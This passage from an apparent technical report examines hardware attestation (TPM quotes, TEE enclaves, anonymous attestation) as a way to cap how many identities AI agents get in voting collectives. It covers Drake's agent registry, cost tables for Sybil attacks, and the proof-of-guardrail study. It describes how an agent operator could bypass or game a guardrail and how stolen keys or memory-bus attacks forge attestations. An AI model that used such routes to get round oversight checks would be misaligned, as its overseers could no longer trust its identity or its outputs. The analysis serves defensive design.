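The Validation Registry is the part of ERC-8004 that could carry hardware attestations, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main network of any of the three chains. Even a working one would do little to solve the rating problem. Its verdicts concern the work of the agent under review, so an attestation might show that D ran a particular program on a genuine processor. A, B and C could still rate D from free wallets, because the Reputation Registry doesn't require any attestation from reviewers.

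## How a hardware-rooted key and attestation work

Suppose the 20 members that maintain the shared tool list decide to admit only agents that keep their keys in hardware. A new operator wants to enrol one agent, which runs on a small server with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip or firmware component that holds keys and signs statements about its machine. The members have never seen the server, so they have to rely on remote attestation, in which hardware on the server signs a fresh statement about the device or its software and another party checks it.

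### Roles in an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to such an exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard.

The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, in this case the server with its TPM. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce that evidence securely. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party, here the collective, uses that result to decide whether to admit the agent. One party can play several roles, so each member could also check the evidence itself.

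A separate verifier's result can reach the members in two ways. In the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier once, receives a signed result and shows it to all 20 members. In the background-check model, each member gets the evidence from the agent and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model needs only one check, but the result may be out of date by the time a member sees it. In both models, the members have to trust the verifier but don't need to understand every manufacturer's evidence format.

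### The endorsement key

Each TPM gets an endorsement key during manufacture, and the private half is meant never to leave the chip. The maker signs a certificate for the public half, and a chain of certificates links that certificate to the maker's root key. The verifier keeps a copy of the root key as a trust anchor, a key it trusts in advance.

The agent's server sends the certificate, and the verifier checks the signatures in the chain. Valid signatures show that the maker has vouched for this key as belonging to a genuine TPM. The verifier must still check that the sender has the chip, because the certificate isn't secret and anyone could have copied it.

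The verifier also has to trust the factory. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in, so they have to protect both the machine that generates the keys and the path to the chip. Generating the key inside the chip avoids the need for this protection, but someone at the factory might still get a certificate for a key they control.

### Credential activation

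*Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only* explains that the endorsement key every current TPM must have can only decrypt, so the chip can't be tested by having it sign a random number with that key. Some TPMs have a second endorsement key that signs, but not all do. The server therefore has its TPM create an attestation key, which signs only statements that the TPM itself has produced. Without that restriction, the operator could write a false report about the server and have the chip sign it.

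The verifier has no reason yet to believe that the attestation key is in a chip. The operator might have generated it in ordinary software and sent it along with the certificate of somebody else's TPM. Google's *Credential Activation*, the documentation for a software library, describes how to rule this out. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specifications, sets out the usual exchange in four steps in *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025):

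1. The server sends the verifier the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of the attestation key, with a description of that key's properties.
2. The verifier picks a random secret s and sends back an encrypted challenge.
3. The server passes the challenge to its TPM, which decrypts it if both keys are present. The server returns the secret.
4. The verifier compares the answer with s and, if they match, issues a certificate for the attestation key.

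The challenge depends on both keys. Let N be a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties. The verifier computes

c = Enc(EK, s, N)

where EK is the public endorsement key. The TPM releases s only if it holds the private endorsement key and has loaded the key whose hash is N. If the attestation key exists only in software, a genuine TPM won't release the secret, and without the TPM nobody can decrypt it.

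These checks establish that both keys are in the same TPM, that the attestation key can't leave it, and that the server could use that TPM during the exchange, but not which computer contains the chip. Under the guidance, that information belongs in a separate document, the platform certificate, in which the computer's manufacturer can describe the machine and its TPM.

A TPM can create many attestation keys, and each of them can pass this test. A collective that wants to limit identities therefore has to record which endorsement key is associated with each one. This conflicts with a privacy option in the protocol, in which the server sends its own TPM's certificate mixed with those of other genuine TPMs. The verifier encrypts the same secret for all of them, so it can confirm that one of the chips holds the attestation key but not which one. It therefore could not detect that two agents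 shared a chip.

The verifier also trusts the TPM's own firmware. Until a recent revision of the specification, users had no cryptographic way to check which version a chip was running, according to Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025). Chips that support the new feature can have an endorsement key tied to one firmware version.

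For other chips, the 2025 guidance offers a different exchange, in which the verifier generates a one-time key and encrypts it for the endorsement key. The TPM uses the one-time key to authenticate a statement that identifies the attestation key and the firmware version, so the verifier can reject versions with known flaws. But the firmware itself reports the version number, so this check is probably better at finding owners who haven't updated their chips than at exposing firmware an attacker has altered.

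### Measurements and the quote

The next question is what software the server is running. In a measured boot, each stage of start-up computes a hash of the next stage before running it. The firmware measures the bootloader, for example, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The TPM collects these hashes in special registers. When it receives a new hash h, it changes a register from R to

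R′ = H(R ‖ h)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The result depends on every hash so far and on their order. Until the server restarts, software can add to the main boot registers but can't choose their values, so a program that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it.

To report these values, the TPM produces a quote. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number n that it has never used before, and the TPM signs the register values P together with that number:

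σ = Sign(AK, P, n)

Here AK is the private attestation key. The verifier checks that the signature matches the attestation key it certified, that n is the number it sent, and that P matches the values for software it has approved.

If all three checks succeed, the verifier knows that the TPM recorded an approved sequence of software and signed the record after receiving the challenge. The verifier still has to trust the source of the measurements because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM doesn't inspect software but relies on another component to pass it the hashes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) calls the first link in this chain the root of trust for measurement, and warns that if it isn't trustworthy, all later evidence is suspect. The verifier also has to trust that the approved software has no serious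 flaws, because a hash identifies a program without showing whether it is safe.

A quote from the main TPM may leave out parts of the computer. Disk controllers and graphics accelerators often have their own processors and firmware, and the Trusted Computing Group warns against assuming that one root of trust covers them all. This could matter for an agent whose language model runs on a graphics accelerator.

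### What makes a quote fresh

Without the nonce, the operator could start the server with approved software, save a quote, restart it with different software and keep sending the old quote. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but only if the device has a trustworthy clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments don't have one.

The third option is an epoch ID, a value that a distributor periodically sends to everybody. Each device includes the latest one in its evidence. This would be convenient for a large collective, since nobody would have to generate and remember a separate number for every agent, but the members would depend on the distributor.

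All three methods establish when the TPM signed the quote, not when the hashes in it were recorded. If the server started three months ago, a quote signed this morning may contain three-month-old hashes. An intruder who has since taken over a running program might not have changed any of them. The server's state can also change immediately after the TPM signs.

### A key for the agent's votes

The agent still needs a key to sign its votes, since the attestation key signs only the TPM's own statements. The server can have the TPM create another key and use the attestation key to sign a statement that the TPM holds this new key. The collective then adds the new public key to its membership list, which gives the agent an accepted identity.

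A valid signature on a vote now shows that somebody used that chip, but not that the agent wrote the vote, because the TPM normally signs for any program that has permission to use the key.

### Attestation from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can tie a key to a particular program. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, is meant to be unable to read or alter the code and memory inside this protected area, which is often called an enclave. When a program loads, the TEE computes a measurement m, which is a hash of its code. The program can later request an attestation, a document that contains m and a field d for data of the program's choice:

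σ = Sign(platform key, m, d)

The certificates for the platform key lead back to the company behind the TEE, such as Intel or Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Suppose the agent's software runs in an enclave. When it starts, it generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and asks the verifier for a nonce n. It then requests an attestation with

d = H(public key ‖ n)

The verifier first checks the signature and certificates to confirm that a genuine TEE produced the document. It then compares m with a measurement it computed from the published source code to confirm which program was loaded. Finally, it recomputes d to confirm that this program supplied this public key in response to this challenge.

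The verifier has to trust that the company protects the platform key and that the enclave isolates the program from the rest of the machine. It also needs to know that the program handles its own key properly, which somebody has to check by reading the source code. If the program exports the private key, or accepts a public key from outside and puts that in the field, then d doesn't bind the key to the code.

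The new key lasts only as long as the enclave unless the program saves it securely, so an agent that restarts might appear as a newcomer. An operator could also load the same program into 50 enclaves and get 50 keys, all with valid attestations and the same measurement m. The verifier can use m to identify the program, but not to count the operators running it.

Intel's SGX, an early TEE, shows how much control the maker can have. In *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) describe how an enclave's report went to a special Intel enclave, which turned it into a signed quote that outsiders could check with a key from Intel. Even third-party attestation services depended on another Intel enclave. Sfyrakis and Gross called this a closed ecosystem under Intel's total control.

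### A genuine device, the loaded code and the code's output

Credential activation shows that a key is in a genuine device, and a measurement shows that certain code was loaded. Neither shows that a particular output came from that code. To show this, the signed statement must also cover the output, and only that code can be allowed to request it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that covers both the code and its output. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers against safety rules. A developer can advertise a guardrail without ever switching it on, and a remote user can't tell.

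Jin and colleagues put a published guardrail in a TEE together with a wrapper program that passes everything the agent receives and produces through it. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private, so the measurement doesn't cover it. For each question x and response r, the wrapper sets

d = H(x, r)

and requests an attestation. The user can check m against the published code and d against the question and the response.

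With the measurement alone, a dishonest developer could run the approved program but send users answers from a different one. Including d in the signed document prevents this, because an answer from the other program has a hash that doesn't match and so fails the check.

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the language model. They changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and the check caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the result mostly shows that the software worked as intended.

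Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a typical server that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory.

The agent's model and the content-safety model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the enclave on external services. The attested code shows which service the wrapper contacted and how it checked the connection, but not what the service did with the request. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services.

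Even a guardrail that runs correctly can miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of it in the test data. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text such as prompts. They say that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

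A collective that adapted this method to votes would have to hash the question along with the response. Jin and colleagues allow developers to hash only the response when the link to the question isn't needed, but if a vote consisted of just the word "add", the operator could then present an attested vote for one tool as a vote for another. Each ballot would also need its own random number to prevent the operator from reusing an old vote if the same question came up again.

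The operator might still run the agent several times on the same ballot and submit only the vote it liked. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and each vote would have a valid attestation. The collective could prevent this by accepting only the first vote from an enclave that keeps a reliable count, but the published code would have to include that rule.

### Proposals for agents

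*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes combining a TPM or similar hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. This version expired on 2 October 2026.

Under PTV, an agent generates a proof on its own machine that it carried out a task correctly with an authorised model. It then sends the proof, but not the model or the underlying data, to a shared hub, and a verifier checks it. The hub's nodes use a Byzantine agreement protocol to keep a common log. For example, a hospital's agent could prove that it had checked a patient's eligibility without sending out the patient's records.

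If zero-knowledge proofs worked for language models, they would be stronger evidence about an output than a TPM quote. Damodaran reports that producing a proof takes a median of 187 milliseconds, but the draft doesn't specify the computation benchmarked or the model's size. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a proof would take for a modern language model, especially since Jin and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs as having prohibitive overhead compared with TEEs.

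The hardware part of the draft also needs work. It selects only a TPM register that covers early start-up, so the quote would contain no information about the agent's own software. The draft requires agents to replace their endorsement keys every 90 days, but the chip's maker certifies that key during manufacture, and a verifier may need it to recognise the chip. Each new key would need a new certificate, and without a link to the old key, the same chip could look like a new device four times a year. The draft also has smaller mistakes, such as a sample SHA-256 hash with 65 hexadecimal digits instead of 64.

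Damodaran's threat model covers impersonation, altered software and faulty hub nodes, but not Sybil attacks. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) aims to resist Sybil attacks by having automated senders attach hardware-backed evidence to their emails. It is another individual draft without IETF endorsement.

Standards groups are working on general specifications for attestation. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a March 2026 working-group draft of the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a format for manufacturers and others to supply verifiers with endorsements and expected measurements. A shared format would help a collective whose members use hardware from many makers. The Trusted Computing Group followed its *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) with a draft of *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026). It has also published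 requirements for TPMs that should withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*.

### The chip maker as authority

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted authority, so it is consistent with Douceur's impossibility result, which applies to systems without one. Douceur's example of keys built into hardware was the EMBASSY platform, which he thought might stop Sybil attacks, but only by relying on the authority of Wave Systems, the company behind it. In the TPM enrolment, the chip's maker is the authority. If the maker signed certificates for a thousand keys that existed only in software, the verifier would accept each one as a separate chip.

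Accepting chips from several makers lets more agents join and avoids dependence on one company. But it also exposes the verifier to misconduct or carelessness at any of those makers, because each can certify as many keys as it likes.

Jin and colleagues argue that a trusted outside auditor isn't practical for agents spread over many platforms, because no auditor has everyone's trust. Their own system relies on AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. They see this as an advantage because the developer already uses AWS and doesn't need to trust anyone new. But the user checking the attestation may have no dealings with AWS, and would then have to trust it as an outside party.

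A verifier can avoid relying on the maker by storing the keys of devices it has examined itself. An organisation can also issue its own certificates for devices it owns. Birkholz and colleagues recommend limiting trust to such devices in some cases, because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in ways a remote attacker can't. An open collective can't easily do this, because every newcomer's device belongs to someone else, who may be the person trying to cheat.

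The maker also has a narrower authority than the secretary who checked companies before adding them to the consortium's roster. The maker certifies a chip before anyone has applied to join, and doesn't need to know who will own it. This makes hardware checks much faster than manual ones, but the certificate contains no information about the operator.

Depending on the maker also exposes the collective to technical changes unrelated to voting, which is the danger Douceur saw in relying on internet addresses. For example, according to the Trusted Computing Group, an endorsement key tied to a firmware version changes automatically when the owner updates the TPM. This helps verify that an update succeeded, but a collective that recognised chips only by this key would mistake an updated member for a new one.

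Birkholz and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's endorsement is not enough reason to admit a device. For example, a company that attests its laptops may not want every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer on its network, so it also checks whether it owns the device. An open collective has no list of devices it owns, so it needs some other rule for deciding how many votes to allow per genuine chip.

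## From a genuine device to a limited number of identities

The simplest rule would give each genuine chip one vote. Attestation doesn't enforce this by itself, since one TPM can hold many valid attestation keys. An operator with a single server could enrol all ten identities needed to break agreement among the 20 honest members of the tool-list collective. To prevent that, the collective has to keep a record of which chips it has accepted.

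### A counting rule for devices

The rule needs a scope, meaning the group or registry within which a device may count only once. It then works like this:

1. When an agent applies, the verifier checks its device and computes an identifier for it, usually a hash of the public endorsement key.
2. The verifier looks up the identifier in an index and refuses the application if another identity in the same scope already uses that device.
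3. Otherwise, it records the device next to the new identity. It keeps this entry even after the identity leaves, because an operator could otherwise withdraw an identity with a bad record and enrol the same chip as a newcomer.
4. From time to time, it asks the device for a fresh proof and suspends the identity if none arrives.

The index also stops an attacker from reusing one computer to pass several tests one after another, which was possible with the tests that Douceur analysed. A chip with a certified key is recognisable, so an operator who presents it again a month later gets no additional identity.

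Suppose an operator has d devices, each with e acceptable identifiers, and the collective admits members from s registries that don't compare their records. The operator can then enrol up to

k = d × e × s

identities. The rule allows one identity per device only if e and s are both 1, and neither is automatic. TPMs commonly have certified endorsement keys for more than one algorithm. With two such keys and five separate registries, a single server is enough for all ten identities.

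### Drake's agent registry

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to AI agents and other autonomous machines. Drake runs 1id.com, a service that enrols agents under the scheme. The only other implementations he lists are an email service and a chat platform for agents, and he operates both. The draft therefore partly describes his own products.

Drake's version of May 2026 was due to expire on 24 November. He replaced it with a version dated 27 October, which expires on 30 April 2027. Like his draft on email, it is an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement.

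The scheme's structure is based on the domain name system. Competing registrars check agents' hardware and issue credentials, while a single registry operator keeps the index of devices. A governance authority, which nobody has set up yet, would accredit them and decide which chip makers to trust.

In the October version, an agent with a TPM enrols as follows:

1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. It accepts only one type, a 2048-bit RSA key.
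2. The registrar encrypts a random value for that key. Only the chip can recover the value, and the two sides use it to authenticate the messages that follow.
3. The registrar has the chip create its endorsement key again from a secret seed stored inside it, using a standard template. The result must match the key in the certificate.
4. The registrar has the chip create an attestation key from another fixed template.
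5. The registrar hashes the public endorsement key and sends this fingerprint to the registry operator.
6. The registry operator refuses the enrolment if the fingerprint already belongs to another identity or to a different attestation key.

The same seed and template always produce the same key, so each chip has exactly one acceptable endorsement key, and e is 1. The May version took the fingerprint from either an RSA key or an elliptic-curve key, so a chip with certificates for both could apparently have enrolled twice.

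The May version also allowed a device one identity in each namespace, and anyone who owned a domain name could run a namespace. The October version has a single worldwide namespace for real use, so s is 1 too. As a result, everybody depends on one registry operator, although a successor could take over using stored copies of the records.

Drake has nevertheless weakened his main claim. In May he wrote that creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices. By October he no longer relied on a fixed ratio, only on identities being expensive to get and their holders being accountable for their use. One gap is a TPM command that replaces the seed, which gives the chip a new endorsement key. The chip then counts as a new device if the manufacturer certifies the key, and the registry does not control that certification. A dishonest registrar could also invent fingerprints for chips that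 don't exist, and the index would accept them as long as they were all different.

The software still lags behind the document. When the October version came out, 1id.com was using an earlier TPM enrolment procedure, and Drake had tried the new one on only four chips.

### Trust tiers

Many agents have no physical chip of their own, so Drake sorts identities into five tiers according to the hardware evidence behind them.

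| Tier | Where the key is | What the registry can count |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM, either a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware | Machines |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | Cards and security keys |
| Enclave | A secure enclave in a phone or computer | Keys only |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud provider's key service | Keys only |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Keys only |

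Only the sovereign and portable tiers have a one-device rule. In the others, the registry won't enrol the same key twice, but the holder may be able to make another. A key described as an enclave key might not be in an enclave, because some platforms don't let an outside registrar check, and the registrar may then take the applicant's word for it. 1id.com does this on Apple devices, so a software key could pass its procedure there.

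An identity can move to a stronger group of tiers but never to a weaker one. When an agent upgrades from a software key to a TPM, the registry permanently disables the software key. If the key still worked as a backup, anyone who had copied it could control an identity that others believed was protected by hardware.

A tier describes the evidence for a key, not the agent's conduct. In the May version, Drake argued that a software-only identity with years of good behaviour deserves more trust than a new one with a TPM. That is reasonable for a reputation system, but long records don't show that two identities have different operators.

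### Virtual TPMs and shared servers

A virtual TPM is software that imitates a TPM for a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers on a physical server. Drake noted in his email draft that whoever runs the virtualisation software can create virtual TPMs freely. A customer who rents virtual machines usually pays for each one, but virtual TPMs cost almost nothing to the cloud provider or to an operator who runs virtualisation software on its own server.

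A virtual TPM's certificate typically leads back to the company that makes the virtualisation software. The registrar has to recognise that company and keep the identity out of the sovereign tier. A collective that accepted every valid certificate, without checking whether the issuer made chips or software, could count copies of a program as separate machines.

Honest agents that share a server have the opposite problem. Drake expects a server's TPM to support one sovereign identity, and suggests a physical security key for each further agent. Fifty operators sharing a server would need 49 security keys plugged into it, which an ordinary cloud customer can hardly arrange.

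Excluding agents that run on virtual machines reduces the number of devices an attacker needs. Suppose 12 of the 20 honest agents run on virtual machines and the collective counts only physical devices. Eight honest agents remain, so if the attacker adds k devices, n is 8 + k and f is k. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 now fails at k = 4, and the attacker needs four devices instead of ten. Counting virtual agents equally would let anyone who runs a server add unlimited copies, so the collective's resistance to attack depends heavily on how much weight it gives them.

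### Replaced hardware

Drake lets one identity have several devices because chips fail and owners buy new machines. To replace a device, the agent authorises the change with an active device and then enrols the new one. The registry adds the new device and disables the old one in a single step, and neither can ever support another identity. Adding devices does not add votes, because they all belong to the same identity.

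An operator who loses its only device loses control of the identity for good. Drake intends this, because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a device and take over somebody's identity with a new one. However, the lost identity stays in the collective as a member that never answers, and its operator returns on new hardware under a new identity. Silent members count towards f, the number of faulty members a Byzantine protocol can tolerate, so seven broken machines could stall a collective of 20. Removing members that miss several checks in a row would avoid this.

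The May version also included a test meant to show that two devices were in the same place. Both had to sign the same number within 365 milliseconds. A signal can travel to the far side of the Earth and back in that time, so the test could not show that they were close together. The October version keeps a joint signature for upgrades but makes no claim about distance.

### Rented machines

An operator can rent a machine, enrol it and hand it back an hour later. If the collective checks devices only at enrolment and then accepts votes signed with ordinary software keys, the operator can do this with ten machines in turn and keep all ten identities. The index would not catch this, because it detects repeated machines and each of these is new.

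Requiring repeated proofs largely solves the problem. In Drake's scheme, an agent shows other services an access token, which he suggests should last about five minutes. To get another token, the agent needs a fresh signature from an enrolled device. Each device can support only one identity, so the operator can't transfer ten identities to one machine of its own. It has to keep control of ten devices for as long as it wants to use ten identities.

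An operator may not need to rent devices for long if the important vote takes place just after enrolment. A waiting period before a newcomer's first vote, with checks at unpredictable times, would force the operator to rent them for longer, but honest agents that are often offline might fail the checks.

The TPM produces the same attestation key whenever somebody runs the standard template, so a later customer with access to it could sign as the previous customer's agent. Drake says that anyone giving up a device should first either disable it, which requires a second active device, or retire the identity.

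Either way, the chip stays reserved, and the next customer can't use it for a sovereign identity. An attacker could exploit this by briefly renting each of a provider's physical machines and enrolling it. Honest customers who later rented those machines could not use them to qualify.

### What ten identities cost

If an operator buys k devices at a price of c each, the attack costs

C = k × c

Renting k devices for t hours at r dollars per device per hour, instead of buying them, costs k × r × t dollars. Breaking agreement takes half as many identities as there are honest members, so an operator who pays the same price per device as the honest members spends half as much as they did in total.

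Drake estimated in the email draft that each hardware identity costs about $20 to $2,000, but gave no breakdown. For rented machines, the table uses the hourly prices that Jin and colleagues reported in 2026 for two servers in Amazon's cloud, a basic one and one with an enclave. The table gives the cost of the ten identities that break agreement and of the 21 that outvote the honest members.

| One identity requires | Price per identity | 10 identities | 21 identities |
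|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware at Drake's low estimate | $20 | $200 | $420 |
| Hardware at Drake's high estimate | $2,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 |
| A basic server for one hour | $0.0104 | $0.10 | $0.22 |
| A basic server for 30 days | $7.49 | $75 | $157 |
| A server with an enclave for one hour | $0.192 | $1.92 | $4.03 |
| A server with an enclave for 30 days | $138 | $1,382 | $2,903 |

The rental prices apply to a collective that accepts virtual or enclave keys and allows one identity per rented server. Renting a whole physical machine with its own TPM presumably costs more. Even at the enclave server's rate, renting costs more than buying a $20 device after about 104 hours (just over four days), so a patient attacker will probably buy devices if the collective checks them regularly.

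Drake's estimate was part of an argument about spam, where each identity earns little and the sender needs many. At $20 each, 10,000 identities cost $200,000, which would ruin most spammers. A small collective gets much less protection because an attacker needs only ten identities. A cost of $20,000, let alone $200, would hardly deter an attacker who expects to gain $1 million from a decision.

An attacker may also pay less than the amounts in the table. A company with ten office computers probably owns ten TPMs already, and an intruder who controls other people's computers pays nothing for the TPMs in them. Attackers can reuse devices too, so if the same ten join 50 separate collectives, the low estimate falls to $4 per collective.

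### One pseudonym per scope

A fixed device identifier lets anyone who sees it recognise the agent wherever it appears. In the email draft, Drake warns that a hardware fingerprint allows long-term tracking across all of a sender's messages, and says that mail programs for people must not attach it by default. His registry must encrypt the fingerprints and leave them out of public answers. But each agent still has one permanent public identifier, which Drake concedes can indirectly expose information about the people behind the agent.

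Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, developed a method that lets a collective recognise a returning chip without learning which chip it is. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for TPMs. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. The chip creates a secret number x. An issuer checks the chip's endorsement key and signs a credential for x without learning x.
2. The collective chooses a public text called a basename, such as its own name.
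3. The chip computes a pseudonym P = H(basename)ˣ. Here H turns the text into an element of a mathematical group chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out x from P.
4. The chip signs its message and gives a zero-knowledge proof that an issuer has certified the number x used in P.

A chip always has the same pseudonym within one collective, so the collective can detect two agents on one chip and refuse to give the chip a second identity. The mixed-certificate option in the Trusted Computing Group's enrolment guidance does not allow this detection. In a collective with a different basename, the chip has a different pseudonym, and not even the issuer can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same chip.

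This works only if the issuer certifies one secret per chip. A chip with credentials for ten secrets would have ten pseudonyms in the same collective. So the issuer still needs an index of endorsement keys, although the collectives don't.

The choice of basename determines which of a signer's messages others can link. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) states that messages from the same signer are unlinkable if and only if their basenames differ, and it uses basenames to limit how often anonymous participants can contribute. If the basename included the date, for example, a chip could make one countable contribution a day, and nobody could link its contributions from different days.

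A collective could also use a new basename for every ballot. This would prevent anyone from voting twice in a ballot with one chip or linking a member's votes across ballots. But members could not build up a reputation, which requires a lasting basename, and someone expelled after one ballot could return for the next.

Separate pseudonyms make revocation harder. A collective can ban a pseudonym from its own scope, but it can't warn other collectives, because nobody can work out which pseudonyms the chip has there. This makes devices more valuable to an attacker. An operator caught in one collective can keep using the same ten devices in the other 49, whereas under Drake's permanent identifiers it would risk its reputation everywhere.

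If someone extracts and publishes a chip's secret x, verifiers can compute the pseudonym that chip would have in their scope and reject it. For other cases, *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes two methods that Chen and Li reviewed. The issuer can regularly change its public key and let only legitimate signers update their credentials, but this creates extra work for every honest agent. Alternatively, each verifier can check signatures against a revocation list, which generally takes longer as the list grows.

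Changing the key also requires the issuer to know which chip to exclude. The issuer can easily identify the chip if a theft report includes its endorsement key, but not if the only evidence is an anonymous signature on a dishonest vote.

### Stake, legal identity and personhood

A collective can limit votes by something other than devices, and each alternative counts something different.

| Method | What it counts | What an operator needs to appear as ten |
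|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation with a counting rule | Genuine chips | Ten chips |
| Stake | Money | Ten deposits, if each identity has an equal vote |
| Legal identity | Checked people or companies | Ten people or companies, if the collective counts owners |
| Proof of personhood | Humans | Ten humans who lend their credentials |

A stake is a deposit that a participant locks up and may lose for misconduct. If votes are proportional to deposits, an operator gains no votes by splitting its deposit among more identities. If it deposits S and everybody else deposits H in total, it gets S/(S + H) of the votes. The drawback is that the richest participant has the most votes.

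A fixed deposit for each identity works more like the price of a device. An operator who isn't caught gets the deposit back, so the cost to the operator is going without that money for a time and risking a penalty.

Legal identity is closer to what a vote among operators should count. In *Binding Agent ID*, each user who passes a legal identity check has a blockchain contract listing their agents. Registering a user requires 390,325 units of gas, partly to verify the proof of the legal check, and registering an agent requires 507,763. One user with ten agents pays for ten agent registrations but needs only one legal check. The scheme mainly establishes who is liable for an agent, so a collective that wants to count owners has to add its own rule for that.

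*Binding Agent ID* uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide the user's real name. This creates the same difficulty as hiding a chip, because the system must still detect when one person registers twice. Giving each person one fixed pseudonym per scope would work here too, provided that the institutions doing the legal checks prevented anyone from getting two credentials.

With proof of personhood, an attacker needs people instead of equipment. The root credential that Reid and colleagues propose would let a collective treat all of one person's agents as one voter. The cost of ten identities would then depend on what ten people would charge for the use of their credentials.

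Beyer (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, another individual Internet-Draft, that existing identity systems authenticate software but don't provide a model for anchoring it to a human. The draft describes the problem, not a working scheme. Anchoring an agent to a human would show who authorised it, but would limit votes only if each human had a single anchor.

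Drake deliberately doesn't require a human, so an agent that acts for itself can enrol in his registry on the same terms as one with an owner. That suits a collective that wants to admit such agents, but if one of them controls ten machines, the registry will count it as ten agents.

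## Stolen keys, forged attestations and revocation

A device count limits an operator only if every counted device exists. An operator who extracts an attestation key from its chip can sign statements about devices that don't exist and software that never ran. These signatures pass the verifier's checks because the key and its certificate are genuine. One stolen key can therefore give an operator any number of votes, compared with one vote for a dishonest member of the tool-list collective.

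### Keys for one chip and keys for many

The number depends on what the key's certificate identifies and whether the verifier records it.

| Stolen key | What the verifier records | Identities the operator can add | Who loses access after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for one chip | The chip | One | The operator |
| Key for one chip | Nothing about the chip | Any number | The operator |
| Anonymous key with a fixed pseudonym per collective | The pseudonym | One | The operator |
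| Key that many devices share | Only the group | Any number | Every device in the group |

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the main server TEEs (Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA) all have a chip ID unique to each processor. Intel includes this ID in the certificate it signs for the processor's key, so a thief can't alter it. An operator with a key stolen from such a processor could forge a thousand quotes, each for a different public key, but all of them would trace back to the same chip. A verifier that records chip IDs would accept only the first, while one that checks only signatures and software measurements would accept them all.

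Even with a careful verifier, the one identity admitted can claim to run approved software while running anything else. Its operator also no longer needs the machine to answer demands for fresh proofs, so it could sell the server and still vote.

Other keys belong to a group. AMD can give a cloud provider a signing key whose certificate identifies the provider running the machine. Someone who stole such a key could presumably put any chip ID in a report, because the certificate would not contradict it.

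Sharing a key also makes theft more likely. If m devices hold the same key and each has an independent chance q of losing it, the chance that somebody extracts the key is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With q at one in 100,000 and 100,000 devices, this is about 63%. Revoking the key then disables every honest device that uses it.

Software can create the same weakness even when each chip has its own key. Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, gave every validator the same master key, stored in an SGX enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that they extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

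### Attacks through the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs that use a device connected between the processor and its memory. All three work because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

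Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed an attack called Battering RAM, which uses a module that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The attack let them read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect, and it also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack that only observes encrypted memory. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method against SGX attestation keys.

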